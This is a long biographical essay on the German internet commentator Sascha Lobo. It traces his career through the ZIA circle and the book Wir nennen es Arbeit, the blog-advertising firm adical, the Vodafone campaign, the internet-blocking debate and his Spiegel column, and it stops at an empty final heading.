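# Sascha Lobo: career from Berlin blogger to Der Spiegel columnist

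## Advertising, the blog Riesenmaschine and Wir nennen es Arbeit (2000 to 2006)

Sascha Lobo (born in Berlin in 1975) is a German author, speaker and consultant who focuses on the internet and its effects on work, politics and public life. He has written a weekly column for the website of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* since January 2011. The column at first covered only digital topics and now also covers other contemporary issues, according to Wherever Whenever's *Sascha Lobo*, a biography from a work-culture festival's 2024 line-up. The biography lists digitisation and artificial intelligence as his main fields. He has also hosted a podcast, *Feel the News*, with Jule Lobo, according to Freelance Unlocked's *Sascha Lobo*, another speaker biography. The speakers' agency Premium Speakers lists Volkswagen, the trade-fair company Deutsche Messe and the Fraunhofer research organisation among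 his consulting clients. In 2023 he joined the advisory board of IU Internationale Hochschule, a private German university.

### An agency for the New Economy

In 2000 Lobo founded his first company, an advertising agency that specialised in web-based firms. The internet start-ups of those years, which Germans called the "New Economy", had money to spend on campaigns for a while. The agency went broke after the dot-com bubble burst, according to *Sascha Lobo, Author, Blogger, Web Expert* (2015), a profile by Germany's international broadcaster DW, and *Sascha Lobo*, a biography from transmediale, a Berlin festival of art and digital culture. Its specialisation probably left it with few other customers when the start-ups ran out of money.

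Ten years later Lobo turned the period into a novel, *Strohfeuer* ("flash in the pan"), about a boastful founder whose internet PR agency sells overpriced campaigns and then collapses. In *»Suuuuuuupi! Wirklich!«*, a hostile review for the weekly *Jungle World*, Ströhlein (2010) complained that the narrator sounds exactly like Lobo, with no ironic distance. Despite the resemblance, the novel is fiction and a poor guide to what happened in the real agency.

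After the failure Lobo worked as a freelance copywriter and journalist and wrote for the magazine *Blond*. He also spent many years studying social and business communication at the Berlin University of the Arts, and Wherever Whenever dates his degree to 2013. The DW profile is dated 2015, but it describes him as 37 and still studying, which is consistent with a 2013 degree because he was 37 from May 2012 to May 2013. So his early books, some consulting for the Social Democrats and the start of his *Spiegel* column all came before the degree.

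### Riesenmaschine and the Zentrale Intelligenz Agentur

The blog and the book that made Lobo's name both came out of a Berlin circle called the Zentrale Intelligenz Agentur, or ZIA (German for "Central Intelligence Agency"). The ZIA was a "virtual company", a network of freelance writers and other creative workers who did projects together under one name. *Die digitale Bohème* (2009), a master's thesis in literary studies about the group, says that the writer Kathrin Passig and Holm Friebe founded it in 2002 with other people from around a fanzine, *Luke & Trooke*, and an internet forum, Höfliche Paparazzi ("polite paparazzi"). Friebe was an economist by training who worked as a copywriter and web designer. DW calls Lobo a co-founder as well, which the thesis neither confirms nor rules out, since Passig and Friebe are the only founders it names.

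The ZIA extended the spy joke to people's titles. Its members were "agents", and in early 2009 its website also listed sixteen loosely attached "unofficial collaborators", the East German secret police's term for its informers. The novelist Wolfgang Herrndorf was one of the sixteen. Passig described the whole thing as a combination of a complete nonsense project and a serious company façade. Friebe was more businesslike in a video interview that the thesis quotes, saying that the vocabulary followed from the brand and that anyone who starts using such a vocabulary has to keep it up.

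The ZIA's blog, Riesenmaschine ("giant machine"), started in 2005. Friebe initiated it and wrote for it, and Lobo was its responsible editor. The contributors wrote short ironic commentaries on the blog's "brand-new universe", which in practice meant novelties in shopping and consumer goods. In 2007 Friebe, Lobo, Passig and Aleks Scholz published a selection of the posts as a book.

Riesenmaschine quickly gained recognition. According to Expert Marketplace's speaker profile *Sascha Lobo*, it won the users' prize for best German journalistic blog at the 2005 BOBs, an international blog competition. The larger honour was the Grimme Online Award of 2006, in the category "Culture and Entertainment". The Grimme-Institut's *Grimme Online Award 2006* (2006), a press release of 12 May, announced that the jury had added Riesenmaschine and the news section of the technology site heise online to the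 nominations, bringing the field to 24. In its nomination, the jury praised the way Riesenmaschine picked up phenomena and events of the day in selected texts and pictures, with wit and a critical eye, and sometimes pushed them cheerfully to absurdity. The winners were announced on 2 June.

Friebe and Lobo both wrote advertising copy for a living, so when they made fun of new products they were mocking their own trade. They don't seem to have been embarrassed by this. *Wir nennen es Arbeit*, which they published the same year, contains something like a justification.

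### The argument of Wir nennen es Arbeit

Heyne published *Wir nennen es Arbeit* in 2006. The full title translates as "We call it work: the digital bohemia, or intelligent life beyond permanent employment". The thesis traces the phrase "digital bohemian" to 1995 and to Elisa Rose and Gary Danner, the artist duo Station Rose. Friebe and Lobo turned it into a programme. Their digital bohemians are people who have decided to lead a self-determined life, who "warmly embrace" the blessings of technology, and who use the newest means of communication to give themselves more freedom to act. The first part of the book is about work and the case against permanent jobs. The second describes internet phenomena of the time, all of them success stories, under the then-fashionable label Web 2.0.

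Friebe and Lobo present the employee as the opposite figure. They object to permanent employment itself, even in a well-run firm, because it restricts personal freedom. They argue that companies used to buy people's labour but now want everything else too, including their creativity, enthusiasm, friendliness and feelings. They call this the "soul", and they think firms have begun to treat it as a raw material for profit. In their account, employees who hand it over change as people. They eventually stop seeing their own firm clearly and end up producing bullshit, by which Friebe and Lobo mean work done with deep indifference to how things really are.

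Technology offers a way out of office work, because someone with a laptop and a wireless connection needs no company desk or fixed hours and can in principle earn a living from a café. Friebe and Lobo describe this as an exit from "technological immaturity", a play on Kant's definition of enlightenment as humanity's exit from its self-incurred immaturity. *Die digitale Bohème* points out the awkward implication that, if the immaturity is self-incurred, people still stuck in an office have only themselves to blame.

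The artists and writers of the older bohemia, from the nineteenth century on, had also turned down regular jobs, and most were poor as a result. In Friebe and Lobo's account, they turned night into day and life into art, and so lived at subsistence level. The internet is supposed to break that link between independence and poverty. The journalist Eberhard Rathgeb, whom the thesis quotes, drily described both the analogue and the digital bohemia as people in cafés with no permanent job, except that the digital one has internet access.

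The definition does not clearly separate digital bohemians from ordinary freelancers, because it requires only a decision to live independently and an enthusiasm for new technology. A bookkeeper who chooses to work from home for four clients and does everything by e-mail would qualify. The thesis objects that the definition would cover a considerable part of the population and that it leaves out the creative ambition central to older definitions of bohemia. It proposes a narrower version, in which digital bohemians are intellectuals with artistic or creative ambitions who use the new technology to extend their freedom of action. In practice that meant people who wrote, developed concepts, designed or programmed.

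Friebe seems to have had the narrower group in mind all along. In an interview with *Die Welt*, he contrasted digital bohemians with people who clear out their homes and sell their things on eBay. He said the eBay sellers use many of the same methods but don't need to be able to write a proper sentence, and he pointed to the spelling in their listings. He described digital bohemia as an elite concept. This makes the definition easier to defend but weakens the manifesto. The group saw itself as the forerunner of a general move to freelance work, and a way of life for people who write well is not an obvious model for the whole working population.

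The technology soon stopped setting anyone apart. The author and lecturer Timo Daum later observed that a laptop on the knees and a round-the-clock connection had been normal for a good decade. Many people who live this way have permanent jobs.

### Money, reputation and one example

The book's best-developed example is Friebe and Lobo's own generation and its experience of the dot-com boom. In the late 1990s, internet companies needed staff quickly. Job descriptions were vague, there was no set route into the trade, and applicants could manage without much technical knowledge. People with humanities degrees and artistic interests got in, became familiar with the technology, and came to like working without much supervision. Then the market crashed and the jobs disappeared. The "collateral benefit", Friebe and Lobo write, was that a whole generation of aesthetes had come into contact with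 the latest information technology and could now use it for their own projects.

This is a convincing account of how Lobo, Passig and Friebe got where they were, but it is weaker as a general recipe because their example depends a good deal on having started early. The sociologist Alexandra Manske, whose research on insecure work the thesis draws on, writes that after 2001 competition in the same trade increased, openings became scarcer, and a sellers' market for creative work became a buyers' market. According to the thesis, the ZIA's circle felt this only to a limited degree because its members were already established. Many others had to do what clients wanted or risk their livelihood.

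Artus (2007) gives a critical summary of how digital bohemians make money in *Der Bohemien zahlt selbst* ("The bohemian pays for himself"), a report for *Jungle World*: hobbies yield money, every idea is a business idea, and friends become "contacts". In this account, digital bohemians live on commissions, grants and sponsorship, and compete for attention because it brings in this income. The ZIA also offered clients diagnoses of current trends. Artus suspects that digital bohemia was itself one of these diagnoses, which would make the book a sort of advertisement for the firm.

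Advertising has a place in the theory too, and this is where the justification comes in. As Artus reports the book's position, the digital bohemian knows that nobody stands outside capitalism and that every counterculture so far has only given it fresh ideas. Bohemians also know that they are the people marketing departments most want to reach. So they may as well make use of that value to get their own projects done on their own terms. (Lobo acted on this in 2007, when he co-founded a company to sell advertising space in blogs.)

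Friebe and Lobo cite the Moleskine notebook as evidence that the bohemian ideal had commercial appeal. They call it the bohemian object par excellence and argue that the more people carry one, the further the ideal of a life spent travelling and creating has spread through society, deep into the respectable middle class. This is probably true as far as it goes, but a notebook costs only a few euros, so its sales are weak evidence of how many people would risk giving up a salary.

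Manske writes that informal social ties took the place of personnel departments in the internet trade generally, because it had no established qualifications or career paths. The thesis puts this in the terms of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who distinguished money from cultural capital (education, taste, finished works) and social capital (useful connections), and held that the last two together can produce symbolic capital, roughly reputation. The ZIA gained an unusually large amount of this symbolic capital in 2006. Riesenmaschine won the Grimme award, Passig won the Ingeborg Bachmann Prize, one of the best-known prizes in German-language literature, and *Wir nennen es Arbeit* gave the whole circle a name that newspapers could use. Lobo won the Erik Reger literature prize in 2007.

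### The question of income and the 9to5 festival

*Rezension* (2007), a review of *Wir nennen es Arbeit*, calls the book primarily a manifesto for a way of living and working. It asks whether communication technology really allows people to combine a self-determined life with an adequate income.

Good figures on the earnings of digital bohemians are hard to find. The closest in the thesis come from a survey by the professional association of visual artists in Berlin, a city with about 5,000 professional artists in 2007. Only 15 per cent of respondents could live on their own income. The others taught, waited tables or designed websites. A critic quoted in the thesis describes a new "screen proletariat" in advertising agencies and internet firms, made up of nominal freelancers who worked like staff and others hired project by project. Because the survey covered visual artists, the 15 per cent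 figure shouldn't be applied to Lobo's circle, but it does concern people in the same city, some of them in the same trades, who had made much the same choice.

Manske's description of the circle suggests the opposite. She counts about two dozen figures from Berlin's cultural scene who were successful by then, plus their networks. All were born around 1970 and were well or very well educated, but only some were financially comfortable. Friebe and Lobo based their picture of the new working life on this circle, which is a bad sample because most of the people who had failed were no longer visible in it.

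In late summer 2007, the ZIA's circle held a festival named after the book, "9to5 – Wir nennen es Arbeit", at the Radialsystem, an arts venue in Berlin. Friebe was one of the organisers. The festival was billed as the first trade fair, or holiday camp, of the digital bohemia. For three days people worked and lived side by side, with talks, training, yoga, massage and a boat trip. Artus attended and found it emptier than the organisers had hoped.

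Artus's report contains the sharpest criticism of the book. Digital bohemians, Artus writes, stay up at night and let work take over their lives, yet still live at subsistence level. Germans already knew such people as freelancers, artists or "Ich-AGs" (one-person businesses that unemployed people set up with a state subsidy). They escape what Friebe and Lobo call the rat race of employee culture, but enter another one, for commissions and attention, in which the working day has no beginning or end. Artus also turns Friebe and Lobo's argument about the soul against them, asking why it is liberating to sell one's own enthusiasm and feelings if it is sinister for a company to want them from its employees. The only difference Artus can find is that digital bohemians have to pay for the kind of creative weekend that a company would buy for its employees.

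Artus concedes that choosing when, where and with whom to work feels good, at least at first. Arguably, that freedom is worth something even if the pay is bad, and someone who can turn down a client has a power that most employees lack. But turning down clients requires savings or a reputation, and the survey of artists suggests that many people in Berlin had neither.

Friebe and Lobo answered the criticism only weakly. Lobo conceded a little in a 2008 book on procrastination, in which he and Passig admit that technology far too often simplifies one part of life while complicating another. The critics, however, had objected about money and pressure, not technology. At the festival, audience members raised the contradictions and their own self-doubts, but according to Artus, Friebe and his colleagues dismissed them, sometimes ironically.

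The last evening was devoted to improving the world, and the programme had promised to gather all the radical ideas into a political agenda. One participant at the closing sit-in remarked that there was still no real vision or project that people could fight for together. Then somebody who had taken the book's advice said they were afraid of going back to working alone, where anyone who fails has only himself to blame. The joke about Kant had implied the same thing. Friebe then stepped in and declared the event over, exhausted but happy.

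## Selling advertising and advising politicians (from 2007)

### adical and the other bloggers

In 2007 Lobo founded adical with Johnny Haeusler and Tanja Kreitschmann of the Berlin blog Spreeblick. The company, later renamed adnation, sold advertising space in blogs. The timing looked good, as German online advertising had brought in about 1.91 billion euros in 2006, 84 per cent more than the year before, according to industry figures in the trade magazine *bank und markt* ("Blog-Werbung professionalisiert sich", 2007). Blogs had largely missed out on this. Companies saw bloggers as extremely critical people with money to spend, and weren't sure how to approach them.

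adical gave these companies one firm to deal with. By June 2007 it represented more than thirty of the larger German blogs, which had several million page views a month between them, and advertisers signed their contracts with adical instead of with each blogger. The founders accepted only selected blogs, to reassure companies about where their names would appear. They refused to sell pop-ups or advertisements that slide over the page, on the grounds that these annoy readers, and they planned new formats such as a banner on which readers could leave comments. (This was a brave thing to offer companies that were nervous of bloggers, as Vodafone's experience with public comments two years later suggests.)

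The magazine's account covers the contracts but not how adical divided the income with its blogs. As a rough comparison, the blogger Robert Basic, who sold the advertising space on the blog Basic Thinking without a network, offered intermediaries a 33 per cent commission, or 99 euros on a 300-euro placement (Basic Thinking, *Werbekonzept II Rechenbeispiele*, 2007). Basic warned them not to share the commission with advertisers, because secret discounts undermine fair pricing, and told them to send him anyone who wanted to pay less.

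Three million page views a month, spread evenly over thirty blogs, would give each blog 100,000. At an illustrative price of ten euros per thousand views, each would bring in 1,000 euros a month before adical took its share. Real traffic would have been much less even, so a few popular blogs would probably have earned a useful amount and most of the others very little. The network would therefore have helped only some bloggers with the problem of income that *Wir nennen es Arbeit* had left open.

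Many bloggers considered advertising for companies an insult to their subculture and feared it would end their independence. The worry makes particular sense for blogs, because people often read them as the private opinions of someone with no reason to flatter a product. A blogger who earns money from a phone company has a reason to praise its products, even if the company never asks for anything.

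bank und markt thought that both sides could gain. Some companies were using invented characters to praise their brands in blogs, or paying established bloggers for friendly posts, and the chance to advertise openly might reduce this. The contracts might help too, since a company that deals only with adical has less opportunity to put pressure on a blogger about what appears in the posts.

Newspapers have traditionally handled the problem in much the same way, by having an advertising department, rather than editors, talk to clients. But the separation protected adical's ordinary members better than its founders, because a company negotiating with adical was already talking to the people behind Spreeblick. A contract also doesn't stop bloggers from voluntarily keeping quiet to protect their income.

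Lobo was open about his commercial interests. Transmediale's biography calls him a controversial figure among bloggers and says people took his straightforward use of his blog's economic potential as a provocation. It adds, fairly, that the reaction showed how poorly defined the ethics of blogging were. Bloggers had not agreed on whether they were bound by the rules on advertising that journalists had, at least on paper.

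By 2010 the debate had shifted to pay. In *Tagebuch oder Werbeplattform*, a master's thesis on paid blog reviews, Fuchs (2012) describes a talk in Vienna by the fashion blogger Mary Scherpe. A champagne brand had sent bottles to bloggers and asked them to link to its new company blog, and many did. Scherpe argued that such links are usually worth far more as advertising than bloggers get for them, and that most bloggers still didn't tell readers when a company had paid them. She supported working with companies if the pay was adequate and the advertising was clearly labelled. adical meets both conditions fairly well, since readers can normally recognise a banner as an advertisement, and a firm negotiating for thirty blogs at once should be able to get better pay than the champagne brand offered.

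### Generation Upload

People objected again in July 2009, when Lobo appeared in a television commercial for Vodafone. The phone company's German branch was relaunching its brand and opened its press conference to comments from anyone on the web. About 2,100 arrived during the event, far too many to answer.

The Berlin agency Scholz & Friends created the campaign, which addressed a "Generation Upload", Vodafone's name for people who use new media to shape their lives actively and creatively. Vodafone contrasted them with an outdated "Generation Download", who sat in front of the computer and consumed passively. The description of "Generation Upload" is close to the digital bohemia of *Wir nennen es Arbeit*, which may be one reason Lobo was chosen. On 15 July, the blog Basic Thinking quoted his explanation of the slogan. He said that the word "upload" contained the internet, participation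 and a liking for technology, and that "up" was also a nice direction. The blog called him Vodafone's "brand evangelist", but noted that Vodafone was already denying that he had any such job.

The campaign began on 11 July. The Local, an English-language news site, described the spot, in which a base jumper films his leap on a Vodafone phone while Lobo, with his pink mohawk, and other web celebrities sing along to David Bowie's "Heroes". The closing slogan was "This is your time". Most of the people in the campaign were famous only on the German internet.

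Much of the criticism concerned Vodafone's products. Some of its data tariffs were expensive and came with throttling (slower connections after a certain amount of use) and extra charges for internet telephony. People who upload a lot of video are likely to run into these restrictions. Vodafone responded well at first. It conceded that a partner of Generation Upload would have to offer suitable tariffs and hardware, and said it was working on simpler and fairer data plans. Within days it retreated, pointing to its existing plans, defending throttling as kinder than a fixed limit on data, and ruling out shorter contracts.

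Basic Thinking also pointed out that many of the real uploaders were customers of a competitor. T-Mobile had exclusive rights to sell the iPhone in Germany, and Vodafone sold it only through partner shops and only to existing customers. The newest model had reportedly increased mobile video uploads to YouTube by 400 per cent in a week, and the iPhone was by then the second most popular camera of any kind among users of the photo site Flickr. The blog concluded that Generation Upload might exist, but that its members were not Vodafone customers.

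The cartoonist Ute Hamelmann, another of the campaign's bloggers, fared worst. She wrote a post for Vodafone's blog about being a mother in the age of Twitter, in which she praised her new HTC phone for having a touch screen instead of too many buttons. Hostile comments followed on both that blog and her own cartoon blog, and by then some critics were calling the company "Vodafail". The next day, less than two weeks after the campaign's launch, she announced that she was withdrawing from everything to do with Web 2.0. She wrote that the campaign had caused more turbulence than she had expected and that she saw no point in going on if people no longer believed in her as a person. The Local reported, however, that she would stay involved in the campaign and that her cartoons would appear by other means.

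Vodafone's spokesman, Kuzey Esener, regretted her decision. He distinguished malicious anonymous comments from valuable criticism by active, creative people, who he said were what Generation Upload was about. The Local phoned Lobo and reached a voicemail box run by E-Plus, a Vodafone competitor.

Lobo responded on his blog, in an interview with himself. He called the campaign a good prelude to the dialogue Vodafone intended, and said the company and its agency now had to build on it in the right direction or they would miss how Generation Upload was responding. This is sensible advice to a client, but it doesn't address the critics' complaints about the tariffs and about well-known bloggers lending their credibility to a phone company. Esener similarly told The Local that even the negative responses were starting an important discussion. It was therefore hard to tell whether Lobo was speaking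 as a commentator or as a paid performer, which was roughly what people had feared when adical started.

In *Verona Pooth 2.0*, a short column for *Jungle World*, Wittich and Mayer (2009) claimed that about 99 per cent of the bloggers attacking Lobo were simply sour because nobody wanted to buy them, although they were for sale very cheaply. They suggested that anyone could check this by registering with Trigami, an agency that paid bloggers for advertisements disguised as ordinary posts, and collecting its offers. One offer was 32.92 euros for a post about a baby pillow. A few weeks later, a search would show which blogs had published enthusiastic posts about the products, and whether the same bloggers had also written outraged posts about Lobo.

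The 99 per cent is a joke, and the column names no blogger who had done both things. Its point about double standards is reasonable, because a blogger who hides an advertisement in a post misleads readers more than Lobo did by singing in an obvious commercial. But any envy is irrelevant to whether the tariffs were fair.

### The Netzsperren and the Social Democrats

Three weeks before the Vodafone launch, the German parliament had passed a law that helped turn the country's bloggers against the established parties. Ursula von der Leyen, the Christian Democratic family minister, had pushed for the law, which required internet providers to block websites with images of child abuse. It needed the support of the Social Democrats (SPD), who governed in coalition with the Christian Democrats and for whom Lobo did some consulting in these years.

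The Federal Criminal Police Office was to keep secret lists of the sites, and anyone who tried to open a listed site would see a stop sign. The block worked through the domain name system (DNS). When someone types in a website's name, the computer looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server, usually one run by the internet provider. The provider would withhold the address of a listed site and send the user to the stop sign. According to a later Bundestag document, this only makes access harder. The site stays online, and people can still reach it by its numerical address or by switching to a DNS server that doesn't apply the block.

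Supporters of the blocks hoped to take away commercial sellers' market. Opponents wanted the authorities to delete the images and prosecute the people who made and distributed them. In *SPD-Basis rebelliert gegen Anti-Kinderporno-Gesetz*, published on the website of *Der Spiegel* on 11 June, Medick (2009) reported on a motion in which SPD members called the blocks mere screens that left the real offenders alone. They argued that people who want such material look for it deliberately and can easily get around the blocks.

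The opponents also feared, with some evidence, that a system built for one purpose would soon be used for others. Newspapers had quoted Dieter Wiefelspütz, the SPD group's home affairs spokesman, as saying that parliament would have to think in the medium and long term about blocking anti-constitutional or Islamist sites. After furious protests, he denied ever having spoken of an extension. Thomas Strobl, a Christian Democratic MP, openly wanted to discuss blocking again, with violent computer games in mind.

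The SPD had tactical reasons to reconsider. It had just done badly in the European election, in which the new Pirate Party won 230,000 German votes, and more than 100,000 people had signed a petition against the blocks. Björn Böhning, a spokesman for the party's left, and Thorsten Schäfer-Gümbel, its leader in the state of Hesse, backed the motion for that Sunday's party conference to call on the SPD's members of parliament to stop the law. Medick doubted that this would help the SPD overall, because other voters might conclude that the party didn't take child abuse seriously enough.

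The SPD's negotiators instead agreed a compromise with the Christian Democrats. According to *Republikanische Vesper*, an event announcement from the civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union, the main changes were that the authorities had to try deletion before blocking and that the coalition dropped some additional law-enforcement measures. The amendment also gave the federal data protection commissioner, Peter Schaar, a role he didn't want in supervising the lists.

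The compromise did not satisfy the critics. Freude and Kern's *Stellungnahme zum JMStV* describes one of them, the AK Zensur, as an informal alliance of online civil-rights groups, activists, lawyers and technicians. The group refused a last round of talks with the SPD's negotiator after two hours with him had achieved nothing. Spreeblick, the blog of Lobo's partners at adical, published a farewell to the SPD.

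The SPD's own advisory board on internet matters, the Online-Beirat, also publicly called on the party's members of parliament to vote against the law. It declared the compromise "absolutely unacceptable" and said this was clear from how enthusiastically the Christian Democrats had agreed to it. The declaration was the board's collective position, so it is poor evidence of what Lobo himself told the party. But it shows that the party had expert advice against the law before the vote, and that its advisers were willing to embarrass it.

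The coalition passed the law in the Bundestag on 18 June with the SPD's votes, despite the advice and the petition, which had by then gathered about 134,000 supporters. Five weeks later, AK Zensur's *Ludwigsburger Dialog* (2009), a declaration by opponents of the blocks and members of the SPD, listed the signatory Oliver Zeisberger as "SPD-Online-Beirat (dormant)". Either the board had suspended its work or Zeisberger had suspended his membership. Böhning also signed, so critics inside the party had not given up.

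The Online-Beirat had no means of changing the SPD's position before the federal election that September. After the election, the party came to agree that the law was unsuitable, and its executive created a discussion group on internet policy to avoid similar mistakes. Parliament repealed the law in 2011, before the authorities had ever applied it.

### Civic campaigning and later advisory work

Lobo also tried lobbying, in a television film that the channel arte listed for 31 July 2009. In it he explains how lobbyists work behind the scenes, then tries to lobby for free internet for everyone, everywhere and at all times. Freifunk, a movement of volunteers who build free wireless networks, recommended the film to its supporters in *Vom Loboist und freien WLAN* (2009), an announcement whose title puns on "Lobo" and "lobbyist". Freifunk had an interest in the film, because it presents such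 networks as the way to reach Lobo's goal.

His support for free public networks sat a little oddly with the Vodafone commercial, which was less than three weeks old and advertised a company that charged for internet access. Someone can want free public networks and still do paid work for a phone company, but viewers who saw both that month had some reason to wonder which he was really campaigning for. He returned to civic campaigning in a 2014 speech at the re:publica conference, where he urged listeners to fund digital rights groups and, as Jungle World reported, called for a movement to put pressure on politicians.

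His later advisory work is mostly for companies and institutions. His seat on the IU's advisory board is separate from his advice to the SPD, and his consulting for clients such as Volkswagen is commercial. The bloggers' old question about independence arguably matters more here than it did with adical because, unlike a banner on a blog, a consulting contract is invisible to readers unless the columnist mentions it.

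## The Spiegel column since 2011

Lobo's weekly column began in January 2011 on Spiegel Online, as the magazine's website was then called. The site presented several regular columnists under the label S.P.O.N. Jakob Augstein wrote from the left, Jan Fleischhauer from the right, and Lobo wrote about the internet. His column was called *Die Mensch-Maschine* ("The Man-Machine"), also the title of a 1978 album by the German electronic group Kraftwerk. Speakers' agencies often list it as "Mensch vs. Maschine", which wrongly suggests that the title sets man against machine.

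In late 2011 *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story on who controls the internet, and its newsstand sales came close to a record low. *Aktuelles 11. Januar 2012* (2012), a list of recommended reading on the blog neunetz.com, relayed this from the trade site Meedia and remarked that even print readers have had enough at some point. The same list recommended Lobo's latest column. Poor sales of an internet cover are compatible with interest in his column, because a weekly column can rely on a smaller group of regular readers, while a cover has to attract passers-by.

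Lobo later moved well beyond digital subjects. This seems to have been a small step for him. In save.ch's *I don't think a Silicon Valley would be possible in Europe*, an interview from the column's *Mensch-Maschine* years, he said that the digital society is the only society that will exist in the future. On that view, almost any topic belongs in a column about the internet.

### A complaint about "ihr"

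In January 2012, neunetz.com recommended Lobo's column "Flitzpiepe, wir müssen gar nichts!" (roughly "Nitwit, we don't have to do anything!"), about how people address each other online. German has three common words for "you": *du* for one person the speaker knows well, *ihr* for several such people, and *Sie* for anyone the speaker treats formally. Lobo complained about the spread of *ihr*, which he called "digitale Verihrung", using a made-up noun that means something like "ihr-ification" and sounds very close to *Verirrung*, the German for going astray.

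His examples were the commands "click here," "do this" and "take an interest in that." In German, the verb ending in *klickt hier* ("click here") shows that the writer is addressing a group. Lobo noted that the problem is different in English, where "you" can mean one person or many. An English reader can therefore take "click here" personally.

This is a good observation about tone, but it combines two complaints. The formal version, *klicken Sie hier*, is also a command, so *ihr* can't be what makes it bossy. *Ihr* adds the assumption that the readers are a group and that the writer is on familiar terms with them. It can also be an innocent choice, because someone writing for a few thousand strangers is addressing several people. *Ihr* avoids choosing between a *du* that some would find cheeky and a *Sie* that others would find stiff.

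### Snowden and the coined words

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They showed that the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ, were collecting phone and internet data on a huge scale, including from people not suspected of anything. Surveillance became one of the column's main themes. It was still prominent in 2016, when *#rpTEN Speaker Sascha Lobo*, a profile by the re:publica conference's organisers, described him as intensely examining the security services' activities.

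The German government's response was hesitant. Chancellor Angela Merkel had called the internet "Neuland" (uncharted territory) for everyone, and many people laughed at her. *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA was recording about 500 million connections a month from Germany. Germany's foreign intelligence service then said it had probably collected this data itself, abroad, and passed it to the Americans.

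Lobo said that politicians discussing the Snowden affair claimed things that sound good and stressed things that go without saying. The television journalist Sonia Seymour Mikich borrowed this description for a speech on Snowden in late August. Merkel's statement that summer that people on German soil have to obey German law is a fair example. Nobody had disputed it, and it did not address whether anyone was breaking the law.

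Mikich (2013) used the formula to argue that such talk calms citizens' mistrust before it has fully developed. But she also partly blamed citizens, saying that politicians can stay vague only because people know so little about data security, and that it is hard to become sensitive to state surveillance while constantly clicking "Like". Some of the vagueness may also have reflected real uncertainty, since the confusion over the 500 million connections shows that even who had spied on whom was difficult to establish that summer.

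Lobo's language became steadily more combative. In January 2014 he declared the internet "broken" in a newspaper essay, and that spring he spoke on the subject at re:publica. Jungle World complained that the speech was full of self-quotation and big words, and predicted that Spiegel Online's readers would have to get used to some of his coinages, such as *Spähangriff* ("spying attack"), *Spähradikale* ("spying radicals") and *Sicherheitsesoterik* ("security esotericism").

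Each of these terms contains an argument. The German press mostly wrote of an "NSA affair", which suggests a passing scandal, whereas "attack" implies that the government has to defend its citizens. "Spying radicals" describes the security services with a word they use for the people they watch. "Security esotericism" seems to imply that belief in mass surveillance rests on faith, like belief in healing crystals.

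But a reader who accepts the word also accepts the conclusion. Whether mass surveillance prevents attacks is a question of evidence, and calling it esoteric doesn't answer that question. In Lobo's defence, "affair" isn't neutral either, and a columnist with one short text a week has some reason to want memorable words. His coinages probably work best when they label an argument he has already made rather than replace it.

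Jungle World also found the pathos of the speech somewhat paternalistic and compared its style to *Empört euch!* ("Be outraged!"), the German title of a 2010 pamphlet by the French Resistance veteran Stéphane Hessel. The title is a command in the *ihr* form. Lobo was now telling a crowd what to do, two years after he had made fun of people who did that.

### Cologne and general politics

On New Year's Eve 2015, groups of men sexually assaulted and robbed women around Cologne's main railway station. Hundreds of women went to the police, and many described the attackers as North African or Arab. Germany had taken in a very large number of asylum seekers that year, and the assaults quickly became part of the public debate about them.

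Lobo responded with a column on the escalation of what re:publica translates as "national social-ism". The hyphen breaks up the name of the Nazis' ideology so that "social" stands out. He probably also meant the word to refer to social media, since he often wrote about the odd course of discussions there. The coinage is much riskier than the ones about surveillance, because a word that recalls the Nazis can easily seem to describe both the people who used the assaults to stir up hatred of refugees and those who were angry about the assaults themselves.

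The Cologne column also shows how Lobo often works. He takes an event, finds a general development behind it and gives that development a name. This lets him say something about the news that readers won't get from a report, but he also risks seeing a trend in one week's bad news. The organisers of re:publica praised the "healthy mix of subtlety and indignation" in his columns, but they did so while advertising his next appearance.

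### Artificial intelligence as a second industrialisation

Lobo's interest in artificial intelligence (AI) predates the excitement that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OMR, a digital-marketing festival in Hamburg, said in 2024 that AI had been part of his educational work for around ten years, with a focus on digital transformation.

Lobo writes on his website that AI will change the economy and society as comprehensively as industrialisation did, so people need to understand it quickly. When Hort (2025) asked him to explain this in *If we want to shape the future, we have to embrace this*, an interview for the magazine of the robot manufacturer KUKA, he said that industrialisation had led to the world as we know it today. He also called the change brought by AI an experiment that people have to embrace if they want to shape the future.

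The comparison is about the size of the change, not who will gain from it. Industrialisation eventually made most Europeans much richer, but it ruined many of the hand weavers whose work the machines took over, and those in Silesia revolted in 1844. Germany introduced compulsory health and accident insurance for workers only in the 1880s. The parallel could therefore be a reason for people to start using AI as soon as possible, or for governments to protect workers much earlier this time. Lobo's call to embrace the experiment is closer to the first conclusion, but the two are compatible.

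Lobo's call for speed also suits his business, since he gives talks and advises companies on AI. KUKA, which published the interview, sells machines that automate factories. These commercial interests are a reason to look for arguments beyond the historical comparison, especially on how fast a particular company or worker needs to act, though he may still be right about the size of the change.

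## Conference speeches, later books and podcasts

### Lobo at re:publica

Lobo has given his best-known speeches at re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society. He spoke at the first one, in 2007, and returned often enough to treat the audience as old acquaintances. Around 2009 he was inviting his Twitter followers to parties at his home. In 2016 re:publica noted that he could no longer do this because he had 336,000 followers.

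His main talks there include:

- 2010: "How to survive a shitstorm", a year after the Vodafone commercial had landed him in one
- 2011: "Jüngste Erkenntnisse der Trollforschung" ("latest findings in troll research"), on people who disrupt online discussions for fun
- 2012: a "surprise lecture", with no subject announced beforehand
- 2013: a second surprise lecture
- 2014: a speech on "the state of the nation"
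- 2016: "The Age of Trotzdem" (*trotzdem* means "nevertheless")
- 2019: a talk on *Realitätsschock*, the book he published later that year

The 2010 talk helped to make *Shitstorm* an ordinary German word for a wave of online outrage. (It is a good deal less rude in German than in English.)

The mood at re:publica was still hopeful in 2012. Der Tagesspiegel (2012), which reported on Lobo's surprise lecture there, called the conference a gathering of net optimists but noted that a pessimist had opened it, the American law professor Eben Moglen, who wanted a new fight for freedom. Lobo later said he had been one of the optimists.

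A year later he was promoting Reclaim.fm, a project that copies a person's social media posts to their own WordPress blog, so they keep the posts if a company closes their account or changes its rules. This was a sensible answer to people's dependence on a few large platforms, but it did nothing about surveillance. A month after the 2013 conference, newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents.

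### The broken internet

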